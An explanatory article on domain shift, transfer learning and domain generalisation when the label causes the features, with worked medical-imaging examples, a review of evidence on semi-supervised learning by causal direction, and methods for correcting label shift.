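# Domain generalisation and transfer learning when the label causes the features

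## What are domain shift, transfer learning and domain generalisation?

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes) trained to recognise tumours in tissue images from some hospitals may make many more mistakes at the same task in another hospital. Transfer learning and domain generalisation are two responses to this problem. In transfer learning, engineers reuse what a model has learned in one setting and adjust it with data from the new one. In domain generalisation, they have no data from the new setting, so they train a model on several known settings and try to make it work elsewhere too.

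A standard test case is Camelyon17, the tumour task in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. It contains about 456,000 small square patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, supplied by five hospitals. The input is a patch, and the label is whether it contains tumour. Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it, and differences in staining are probably the main source of variation between the hospitals. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), a detector trained on a mix of hospitals classified 86.0% of the Camelyon17 test patches correctly, but its accuracy at single hospitals ranged from 75.9% to 92.6%.

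### Domains, risk and representations

*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), a survey of causal methods, defines a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. In practice, a domain (or environment) is one source of data, such as one hospital. Its joint distribution pₑ(x, y) gives the probability of every pairing of an image x with a label y, so it covers both how common tumours are at hospital e and what tumorous and healthy tissue look like on that hospital's slides. X and Y are the input and label as random variables, E is the variable that indicates the domain, and m is the number of training domains.

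The risk of a predictor f in domain e is its expected error there:

Rₑ(f) = Σ pₑ(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of x and y, and the loss ℓ scores a single prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Nobody knows pₑ exactly. What people minimise instead is the average loss on the n training examples they have, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or simply ordinary training. With several domains, ERM pools the examples and ignores where each came from. A hospital that supplies most of the slides therefore carries most of the weight.

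*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two parts, f = w∘φ. The function φ turns an image x into a representation φ(x), usually a list of numbers, and a simple predictor w turns that representation into a label. If φ discards the colour of the stain, that colour cannot affect the predicted label, whichever w is used.

### Which part of the distribution has moved?

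Every joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

pₑ(x, y) = pₑ(x) pₑ(y|x) = pₑ(y) pₑ(x|y).

In the first product, p(x) is the frequency of each kind of image and p(y|x) is the probability of a tumour given the image. In the second, p(y) is the frequency of tumours and p(x|y) describes the images that tumorous or healthy tissue produces. Researchers name shifts by the factor that changes. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, a hospital may see older patients, but the probability of a tumour given the image is the same as elsewhere. Under label shift, also called prior shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, as when tumours are rarer but look the same. A change of mechanism alters the conditional factor. Two hospitals may grade identical images by different rules, which changes p(y|x), or stain identical tissue differently, which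 changes p(x|y).

The most obvious difference between clinical sites may be how common the disease is, as *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier from Duke University on two other collections of mammograms. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a set from the software vendor iCAD. Suppose that, at every site, a malignant mass is three times as likely as a benign one to produce a given image. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the image shows a malignant mass are three times the ratio of malignant to benign cases. The odds are 3 × 36/42 at Duke, a probability of 72%, and 3 × 27/76 at Emory, or 52%. The correct p(y|x) therefore differs between sites for the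 same image, even though p(x|y) is the same.

Real shifts usually change several factors at once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes five kinds of difference: in the patient population, the prevalence of the disease, how the disease appears in the anatomy, image acquisition and annotation. Moffett's group found all five relevant to their three sites. For example, Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and all of Emory's images came from one manufacturer's machines, while most of Duke's came from another's. The model's AUC for malignancy (the probability that it scores a random malignant case above a random benign one) fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the drop could be chance. Its AUC for classifying the edge of the mass fell from 0.95 to 0.63, which chance does not explain. However,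 one cannot tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of the five differences caused it.

The name of a shift also depends on how one factorises p(x, y). *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the loss of accuracy between Camelyon17 hospitals into a part due to p(x) and a part due to p(y|x), and attributes most of it to p(x). Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in this dataset, so p(y) is about one half at every hospital. Since p(x) is the sum of p(y)p(x|y) over the labels, p(x) can then change only if p(x|y) changes. The same change of stain is therefore a covariate shift under the factorisation p(x)p(y|x) and a change of mechanism under p(y)p(x|y).

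### What each setting has to work with

Transfer learning is the broadest of the terms and covers any reuse, in a new domain or task, of what a model learned in an old one. Domain adaptation is transfer learning in which the task stays the same and only the domain changes. Sheth and colleagues reserve the term for the case in which the new domain supplies unlabelled inputs, whereas *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) also allows limited supervision in the new domain. There is less disagreement about domain generalisation, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, define in the common way as learning from source data only.

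| Setting | Data from the new domain during training | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Usually some, often with labels | A predictor for the new domain, possibly for a new task |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs, mostly without labels | A predictor for the same task in that particular domain |
| Domain generalisation | None | One predictor for the same task in domains not yet seen |

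The difference in data leads to a different kind of problem. With some slides from the new hospital, an engineer can estimate which factor of the joint distribution has changed and adapt that factor, keeping the rest. If tumours there are rarer but look the same, a new estimate of p(y) is enough. In domain generalisation φ and w must both be final before the first new slide arrives. Theorists therefore often judge a predictor by its worst domain, and look for the φ and w that minimise

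max Rₑ(w∘φ),

where the maximum runs over all domains e that the predictor might meet, including those outside the m training domains.

Benchmarks do not always apply this severe standard. For domain generalisation, Koh and colleagues typically measure the average error on the test distribution. They use the worst-case measure for what they call subpopulation shift, where every test domain already occurs in training but in different proportions. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) describes the usual split of Camelyon17 as three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. With only one test hospital, the average and worst-case measures are the same.

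### Causes, stable factors and unstable factors

Saying which factor is likely to stay the same requires some causal terms. A variable A is a cause of B if forcing A to take different values, with all else equal, changes the probabilities of B. Forcing a variable to take a value, regardless of what normally determines it, is called an intervention. A randomised drug trial is an intervention because chance, rather than the doctor, decides who gets the treatment. A structural equation writes a variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. A causal graph shows these relationships as arrows from causes to effects, without loops.

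For the tumour task, a simple model has three structural equations:

C := f(Y, N₁), S := g(E, N₂), X := h(C, S, N₃).

The tumour status Y shapes the cells C, the hospital E determines the stain S, and the image X depends on both C and S. The N's are noise. We also let E influence Y, because some hospitals treat more cancer patients. The absence of an arrow from E to C encodes the assumption that a tumour alters cells in the same way at every hospital. It implies that C and E are conditionally independent given Y, written C ⊥ E | Y, so once we know the label, knowing the hospital tells us nothing more about the cells.

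The hospital is a confounder of Y and S, meaning that it affects both, and this produces an association between them even if neither affects the other. Suppose two training hospitals supply equal numbers of patches. One stains its slides dark and has tumours in 80% of its patches, while the other stains them pale and has tumours in 20%. In the pooled data, 80% of dark patches contain tumour, and a model trained with ERM will use this association. At a new hospital with dark slides and tumours in 20% of patches, the rule "dark means tumour" is wrong for 80% of patches.

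The task in this model is anticausal because the label Y is a cause of the input X. The cell structure C is an anticausal factor, which is a property of the input that the label causes. It is also a stable factor, meaning that its causal relation to the label, and therefore p(c|y), is the same in every domain. The stain is an unstable, or spurious, factor because its association with the label varies between hospitals. An anticausal factor can also be unstable. For example, if staff at some hospitals draw pen marks around tumours before scanning the slide, the tumour causes the marks, but the marks don't help predict the label at a hospital where nobody draws them.

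Pretraining a large network does not by itself remove unstable factors from its representation. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that turn tissue images into representations. It looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in the representation and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. From Phikon-v2's representation, a simple classifier recovered the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. The centre information also contributed to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon-v2 confused two cancer types, the closest misleading neighbours came from the image's own centre more than 95% of the time, against 20% by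 chance.

Later work has made some progress. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with its own version of this index and images from 34 centres. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the PathoROB index of every model, towards about 0.9, but made the representation slightly worse at separating the classes. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues, who still found performance drops between centres after correcting both the stain in the images and the centre effects in the representations.

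It is not always obvious whether a task is anticausal. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The edit would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the image is anticausal. It would change a radiologist's reading of the image, so predicting the reading is causal, with the image as the cause. The breast study contains both kinds of label, because biopsies determined malignancy and radiologists judged the type of margin. Camelyon17 has been classified both ways. *Why did the Model Fail?* treats it as causal because pathologists produced the labels by looking at the images, while *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* uses it to test a method for anticausal shifts. Both views are defensible, because an expert's label may be so close to the truth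 that it can stand in for the disease. The direction matters because the distribution of a cause should carry no information about the mechanism that produces its effect, a principle known as the independence of cause and mechanism.

### Why something must stay fixed

No predictor can be robust to every shift. For any two-class classifier f, there can be two domains with the same images, where each image's label is whatever f predicts in the first domain and the opposite in the second. If the loss counts errors, f has risk 0 in the first domain and 1 in the second. Picking a different classifier once the two domains are given does not help, because their labels disagree on every image. Any classifier's two risks therefore add up to 1, and the larger is at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin. Unlabelled images from the new domain would not help either, since p(x) is identical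 in both.

Castro and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about how the domains differ, learning from the training set is "arguably pointless". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise argue that a domain generalisation method must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it.

So each method can offer guarantees only for a restricted set of domains. Correcting for label shift requires p(x|y) to be the same in every domain. Correcting for covariate shift requires p(y|x) to be the same, and also requires training images that cover the range of images in the new domain, because a fixed p(y|x) helps little with kinds of image for which it has not been estimated. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training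 domain, and relies on that predictor remaining optimal in new domains. Data from the training domains can show that such an assumption fails among them, but cannot confirm that it holds for a hospital that has supplied no data.

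## Why does it matter whether the label causes the features?

Every method for handling domain shift has to assume that some part of p(x, y) stays fixed, and the causal direction of a task suggests which part that might be. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued that this direction affects whether the rule for predicting the label has to change when the inputs change, and whether extra inputs without labels can improve that rule. They based both answers on a single principle, the independence of cause and mechanism.

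### The independence of cause and mechanism

If a disease produces a sign on a scan, p(cause) is how common the disease is, and p(effect|cause), the mechanism, is how often the sign appears in people with and without it. According to the principle, neither distribution contains information about the other. A doctor can't infer what the disease looks like from the fact that it is rare, and if its frequency changes, there is no reason to expect its appearance to change too. Schölkopf and colleagues find this plausible for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever their input. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be the same across species even though the genetic sequences differ.

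The disease and the sign are of course statistically dependent, or the scan would be useless. The independence is between two distributions, and one can define it by the length of their descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If two distributions have nothing in common, describing them together saves nothing, so up to a constant

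K(p(cause, effect)) = K(p(cause)) + K(p(effect|cause)).

The reverse factorisation usually lacks this property, because its two factors have the same ingredients:

p(effect) = Σ p(cause) p(effect|cause),

p(cause|effect) = p(cause) p(effect|cause) / p(effect).

A change in either ingredient will normally change both results.

If the features X cause the label Y, then p(x) is the distribution of the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism, and the two can vary independently. If Y causes X, then p(y) and p(x|y) are the pair that can vary independently. A classifier still has to estimate p(y|x), but now both p(y|x) and p(x) depend on p(y) and p(x|y).

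The principle is only a default assumption. It allows mechanisms to change, as when a laboratory switches stains, but assumes that such changes are not systematically linked to changes in the cause. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) points out that they can be linked, because a hidden common cause can influence both distributions and some mechanisms may have evolved together. A screening programme might be a medical example. It brings in more healthy people and also catches tumours while they are small, so p(y) and p(x|y) change together.

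### What happens when the disease becomes rarer?

Let X = 1 mean that the sign is present and Y = 1 that the patient has the disease. The sign appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without, so p(x=1|y=1) = 0.8 and p(x=1|y=0) = 0.2. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease,

p(x=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50,

p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.50 = 0.80.

At another hospital only one patient in ten has it, and

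p(x=1) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The mechanism is the same at both hospitals, but p(x) and p(y|x) differ. The rule "sign means disease" is right for 80% of the patients who show the sign at the first hospital and 31% of those at the second.

Now suppose the feature causes the label instead. Let X be exposure to a chemical that causes the disease, with p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8 and p(y=1|x=0) = 0.2. If the share of exposed people falls from 0.50 to 0.26, the share of people with the disease falls from 0.50 to about 0.36, but the probability that an exposed person has the disease is still 0.8. This is a covariate shift, which one would expect by default when X causes Y. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the predictor may still need adapting if the new inputs were rare in training.

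In an anticausal task, a change in p(x) probably means that p(y|x) has changed too. But if the sign appeared in everyone with the disease and in nobody else, p(y=1|x=1) would be 1 at every hospital, however rare the disease. Class frequencies affect p(y|x) less when the inputs are less ambiguous.

The inputs alone also don't show what has changed. Suppose half the patients at the second hospital still have the disease, but a weaker scanner shows the sign in only 42% of those with the disease and 10% of those without. Then p(x=1) is again 0.26, while p(y=1|x=1) is about 0.81. An engineer who sees only that the sign has become rarer can't tell whether to lower the predicted probability to 0.31 or leave it roughly unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to distinguish the two cases, but these need further assumptions, such as that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise. They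 recommend modelling p(x|y) first and then computing p(y|x) by Bayes' rule, so that a change in p(y) requires only a new estimate of the class frequencies.

*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) discusses a further difficulty, which arises when inputs are unlike any in the training data. An anticausal predictor has to run a mechanism backwards, and the inverse of a simple function can be complicated or unstable. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore expect a model to generalise beyond its training inputs more easily in the causal direction. For anticausal tasks, they propose searching through possible causes, running each one forwards through a model of the mechanism, and keeping one that reproduces the observed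 effect. For instance, one could classify a photograph of a cat by rendering many objects from many angles until one matches.

This guarantees an answer if the causal model is known, deterministic and has finitely many possible inputs, conditions that a medical scan is unlikely to meet. The paper also acknowledges that anticausal learning often works well in practice. One reason it gives is that a label is a coarse property of the cause. For example, it is much easier to tell which digit someone wrote than to reconstruct the brain activity behind it.

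### What can unlabelled inputs add?

In semi-supervised learning, engineers train a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, usually from the same distribution. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of p(x), which can improve the estimate of p(y|x) only if the two distributions are connected. By the independence principle, they are not connected when X causes Y, and Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in that case. When Y causes X, p(x) is a mixture of the class distributions p(x|y) and may show where the classes lie. If images of healthy and diseased tissue form two separate clusters, for example, unlabelled images reveal the clusters, and a few labels are enough to show which is which.

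A deterministic example shows how much p(x) can reveal. Let the cause be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the effect be its square. The effect is below 0.25 exactly when the cause is below 0.5, so half of all effects are below 0.25. In general, the share of effects below a value v is √v, which is also the cause that produces v. Someone who knows that the cause is uniform and the function is increasing can therefore recover the cause of any effect from a large sample of unlabelled effects. Unlabelled causes don't help anyone learn the function from cause to effect, because they are uniform whatever the function is.

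Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) studied this asymmetry for a deterministic, increasing function in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*. They expressed the independence of the input distribution and the function as an orthogonality condition, meaning that two vectors built from them are at right angles. They proved that unlabelled inputs help to interpolate the function if and only if this condition is violated, which they expect only in the anticausal direction. The result makes the 2012 argument precise for this model, but it can't show that real causes and mechanisms satisfy the condition.

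In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) derived how fast the error falls for noisy relationships, given s labelled examples from a source domain and t unlabelled inputs from a target domain. They measured error as excess risk, the expected loss in the target domain minus that of the best possible predictor. With k possible inputs, K classes and one unknown parameter for each component of the model, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to the following quantities.

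| Direction | What differs between source and target | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Nothing, or only p(x) | k/s |
| X causes Y | p(y\|x) | Does not go to zero |
| Y causes X | Nothing | (K + 1)/(s + t) |
| Y causes X | Only p(y) | 1/t + K/(s + t) |
| Y causes X | Only p(x\|y) | K/t + 1/(s + t) |
| Y causes X | Both p(y) and p(x\|y) | (K + 1)/t |

When the features X cause the label Y, the error rate does not depend on t, the number of unlabelled inputs. When Y causes X and the distribution has not shifted, the rate depends on s + t, where s is the number of labelled examples, so unlabelled examples reduce the error as fast as labelled ones, up to constant factors.

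In the last row, the error goes to zero even though both factors have changed and the labelled data are useless. This result depends on Wu and colleagues' assumption that the unlabelled inputs identify all the parameters, which they acknowledge is a strong condition. Our 0.8/0.2 example violates it, because the unlabelled inputs there supply only one number, p(x=1), while the model has three unknowns: the frequency of the disease and the probabilities of the sign with and without the disease. A mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions is identifiable, but only up to swapping the names of the classes, so other information is needed to determine which cluster is the disease.

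Even where the classes form clusters, a method that assumes the wrong kind of cluster can make predictions worse, so the theory shows only that unlabelled inputs can help in anticausal tasks. They can sometimes help in causal tasks too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that they can lower the average error without adding any information about p(y|x), because they show which inputs are common. For example, if a straight line has to approximate a curve, it should fit well where most of the inputs are.

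### The evidence from 2012

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction about semi-supervised learning by sorting the datasets of three earlier studies by causal direction and comparing the published results. They ran no new experiments for this. A dataset counted as "anticausal or confounded" if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. It counted as causal if some features caused the label and none was an effect of it or confounded with it. *Supplementary Material for: On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives the reasons for each decision.

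| Published results | Anticausal or confounded | Causal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 8 benchmark datasets | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Classification, 26 datasets from the UCI repository | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Regression, 31 datasets | 7 | 9 | 15 |

The first study compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers, using 100 labelled examples. The semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anticausal datasets and gave no significant improvement on the causal one. The comparison was loose because the semi-supervised methods did not extend the ordinary classifiers. Some semi-supervised methods also used the test inputs during training, which might help whatever the causal direction.

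The second study, on datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, allows a cleaner comparison because it tested each of six classifiers with and without self-training. In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on those labels. This reduced the error on several of the 13 anticausal datasets, but did not significantly reduce it on the three causal ones.

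The third study compared a semi-supervised form of least-squares regression with the ordinary form. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted these datasets into causal and anticausal before analysing the results. The semi-supervised form had the lower error on all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in error by size and checks whether they favour one method, gave p = 0.0156 for the anticausal datasets and p = 0.6523 for the causal ones.

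These numbers are weaker evidence than they may look. If the methods are equally good, the seven differences have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128 = 0.0156. The reported p-value equals this minimum, which means only that all seven differences had the same sign. The causal result doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a test on nine datasets can easily miss a modest improvement. Each group was also tested against zero, but the hypothesis is about the difference between the groups.

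The sorting of datasets into categories is a bigger problem. The supplement describes the categories for the second and third studies as subjective, and one heart-disease dataset is listed as unclear in one table and anticausal in the other. Some of the reasons are hard to accept. The supplement treats the time until breast cancer recurs as a cause of the shape of the tumour's cells, although the shape was measured first. Another dataset, whose label is birth weight, is classed as anticausal because one feature indicates low birth weight. That feature is practically the label itself, so any method would find it useful. Across all three studies, only 13 datasets are causal, and 27 couldn't be classified. The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit several less interesting explanations.

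### Later tests on language tasks

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, repeated the exercise with more cases from language processing. They treated summarising and parsing as causal tasks, because people write the summary or draw the parse tree after reading the text. They treated judging the sentiment of a review as anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion led to the text. Semi-supervised learning improved results by an average of 0.04% across 55 causal cases in the literature, compared with 1.70% across 50 anticausal cases (p = 0.011).

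Unlike the 2012 tests, this one compares the two groups directly, and it has many more causal cases. But the groups also differ in other ways. A parser has to produce a whole structure, while a sentiment classifier chooses from a few classes, and this alone might affect how much unlabelled text helps. The causal results averaged near zero but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 and both large gains and large losses. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge possible selection bias and say that differences in research effort between tasks may have amplified the gap.

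Jin and colleagues also looked at domain adaptation with a small labelled set from the new domain. The average gain over an unadapted model was 5.18 in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They take this as support, since p(y|x) should carry over more easily when X is the cause. But the result is ambiguous, because if p(y|x) had stayed the same, the unadapted model might already have done well and left little to gain.

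In an artificial experiment, they controlled the causal direction themselves. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version was to be the effect. Semi-supervised training raised the translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text) by 38 points in both anticausal tasks, but by only 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. The anticausal tasks gained more, as predicted, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. In the causal tasks, the correct answers contained random noise that no model could predict. The semi-supervised method also included practice at removing noise from text, which is much of what the anticausal tasks required.

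Perhaps the most direct test of the principle compares description lengths. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Jin and colleagues estimated how many bits neural networks needed to compress pairs of sentences whose original language was known. If the principle holds, encoding the original first and then the translation given the original should take fewer bits than the reverse. It did in five of six datasets. English originals with Spanish translations took 2,080 kilobits in the causal order and 2,427 in the reverse order. The exception was French originals with English translations, which took 759 kilobits in the causal order and 703 in the reverse. Jin and colleagues knew of no established way to test such differences for significance, so five out of six is suggestive at best.

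### How can one tell the direction of a task?

The causal direction depends on where the labels came from, and the name of the task may not reveal it. According to Jin and colleagues, the variable that came first is typically the cause, provided that the other was produced from it and the two do not merely share a common cause. In SQuAD, annotators read Wikipedia passages and then wrote questions about them, so the answer preceded the question and question answering is anticausal. In Natural Questions, the questions were real search queries and the answers came later, so the same task is causal. Translation from English to Spanish is causal if the text was originally written in English and anticausal if it was originally written in Spanish, and most translation datasets contain both kinds of text.

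Handwritten digit recognition is the best-known disputed case. Schölkopf and colleagues consider it anticausal because the intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces the image. Kilbertus and colleagues add that the real cause is a detailed brain state, and that the label "7" stands for all the brain states in which a person intends to write a 7. But if the label is the judgment of someone who looked at the image, like a radiologist's reading, there is a good argument for calling the task causal. If annotators everywhere follow much the same rules and rarely disagree, p(y|x) will be stable across domains, which would help explain why ordinary training does so well on many annotated image collections.

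The two accounts lead to the same predictions for most digits, because the image is clear and the writer and the annotator agree, but to different predictions for ambiguous images. Suppose a certain stroke without a crossbar is equally likely when people intend a 1 and when they intend a 7, and never occurs otherwise. If the label is the intention, the probability of a 7 given this stroke is p(7)/(p(1) + p(7)), which depends on how often people write each digit. If the label comes from annotators who read every stroke without a crossbar as a 1, it is 1 in every domain. So before assuming either kind of stability, one should find out who or what produced the label, and how it was recorded.

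Background knowledge often helps to tell whether features are causes or effects of the label. According to *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, this may not be too difficult in medicine, where causal features bring about an illness and effect features are its symptoms.

Data from a single domain cannot determine the causal direction without further assumptions. Wu and colleagues point out that two jointly Gaussian variables fit a linear model with independent noise equally well in either direction. For many other distributions, only one direction fits. For example, let Y be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X be Y plus independent noise that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For any given Y, the possible values of X span an interval of width 1. But the range of possible Y values depends on X, with a width of 1 in the middle and only 0.25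 at X = 1.25, where Y must lie between 0.75 and 1. Only the model from Y to X has noise that is independent of its input, so under the assumption of additive noise, Y causes X. This method does not help when both variables are binary, as in the example of the disease and its sign.

Comparing several domains can give another clue about whether the label causes the features. In that example, p(x|y) was the same at both hospitals, but p(y|x) was 0.80 at one and 0.31 at the other, as one would expect if Y causes X and only the frequency of the disease differs. The clue is weaker when the mechanism by which Y produces X also differs.

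### Tasks with both causes and effects among the features

Many medical tasks are neither purely causal nor purely anticausal. A doctor who diagnoses heart disease considers risk factors such as age and smoking as well as symptoms and test results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write X_C for the features that are possible causes of the label and X_E for those that are possible effects, and allow the causes to influence the effects directly as well. By Bayes' rule,

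p(y|x_C, x_E) = p(y|x_C) p(x_E|y, x_C) / p(x_E|x_C).

The two factors in the numerator are mechanisms, so by the independence principle p(x_C) contains no information about either. The denominator, p(x_E|x_C), does contain information about them, because it is the sum of the numerator over all labels. Unlabelled data can therefore help through the denominator, which is the distribution of symptoms among people with given risk factors.

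Including a cause of the disease, such as smoking, among the features turns part of the label shift into a covariate shift, provided that the disease rates among smokers and non-smokers stay the same. Suppose that half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers have the disease, and that the sign again appears in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of those without. A smoker with the sign then has the disease with probability 0.80, and a non-smoker with the sign with probability 0.31, whatever share of the hospital's patients smoke. If a model uses only the sign, its correct prediction for a patient with the sign depends on that share, and is 0.63 if half the patients smoke and 0.39 if a tenth do.

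Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed conditional self-learning to make use of the unlabelled data. For each class, the method uses the labelled examples to fit a function that predicts the effects from the causes. It then finds the unlabelled example that one of these functions fits best, gives it that function's class, refits the function, and repeats until every example has a label. They tested it on three artificial datasets and two medical ones, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients in each medical run. On the diabetes data, it classified 65.9% of the unlabelled patients correctly, compared with 62.6% for ordinary logistic regression. On the heart disease data, it classified 71.9% correctly, compared with 52.6%. It was the only semi-supervised method to beat logistic regression on all five datasets.

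However, a standard semi-supervised method that ignores the causal structure reached 74.6% on heart disease. On diabetes, another of their models, which used no unlabelled data, reached 66.9% and did better than conditional self-learning. The comparison gives some support to using the causal structure, but two small medical datasets can't establish how much it helps.

Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, extend the analysis to features that are neither causes nor effects of the label but influence one of its effects. They call these features spouses of the label. The make of a scanner is an example, since it affects the image but not the disease. In a graph with no other connections, a list of the scanners in use does not help a model learn to diagnose the disease. Unlabelled images together with the make of scanner can help, because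 p(image|scanner) depends on both how common the disease is and how it looks on that machine. Moore and colleagues train a separate generative model for each mechanism, or in some graphs two mechanisms jointly, and use the models to produce artificial labelled examples for a classifier. They report better results than the existing methods they compared, on simulated and real data. But they assume that the causal graph is known in advance, which requires considerably more knowledge than whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

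## How can a classifier be transferred when class frequencies or class appearance change?

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on its own labelled patients, and a second hospital wants to use it but can supply only scans, without diagnoses. Let p be the distribution of scans x and diagnoses y at the first hospital (the source domain), and p′ the distribution at the second (the target domain). Predicting diagnoses at the second hospital requires p′(y|x), but the only new data are a sample from p′(x). Whether that sample is enough to adapt the classifier depends on which kinds of shift we are willing to assume are absent.

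### Why weighting by the inputs goes wrong

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each source example the weight p′(x)/p(x), so that inputs more common in the target domain count more in training. If p(y|x) is the same in both domains, p′(x, y) equals p(x, y) p′(x)/p(x), so the weighted source data behave like labelled target data.

Under label shift, these weights are wrong. In the earlier example, 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people show a sign. When the share of ill patients fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the share with the sign fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Patients with the sign therefore get the weight 0.26/0.50 = 0.52, and patients without it get 0.74/0.50 = 1.48. Ill and healthy patients with the sign get the same weight, so 80% of the weighted patients with the sign are still ill, but the correct figure is 31%. The share of all patients who are ill is also wrong in the weighted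 data, at 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or 36%, instead of 10%.

The weights should depend on the label instead. Let β(y) = p′(y)/p(y), which is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for ill patients and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for healthy ones. Since p(x|y) has not changed, p′(x, y) = β(y) p(x, y). But β depends on p′(y), which cannot be estimated by counting because the target data have no labels.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

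Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate may well be higher still, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to miss it in doubtful cases. Their method works out the true rate from the kinds of mistake the classifier makes:

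1. Split the labelled source data in two and train the classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, measure the confusion matrix A. Its entry for prediction i and label j is p(ŷ=i, y=j), where ŷ is the predicted label.
3. Run the classifier on the target inputs and record r, the share of inputs that receive each prediction.
4. Solve the linear system Aβ = r for the weights β.
5. Retrain the classifier on source data weighted by β(y), or keep it and correct its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

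The fourth step works because the classifier's prediction depends only on x. If p(x|y) is the same in both domains, people with the disease receive each prediction as often as before, so p′(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Therefore

p′(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) p′(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) β(y),

where the sums run over the labels. This gives one linear equation for each possible prediction.

If the classifier predicts disease whenever the sign is present, the equations in our example are

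0.4 β(1) + 0.1 β(0) = 0.26,

0.1 β(1) + 0.4 β(0) = 0.74,

and the solution is β(1) = 0.2 and β(0) = 1.8, as it should be. With two classes, one can also solve directly for the new frequency q of the disease: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26, so q = 0.1.

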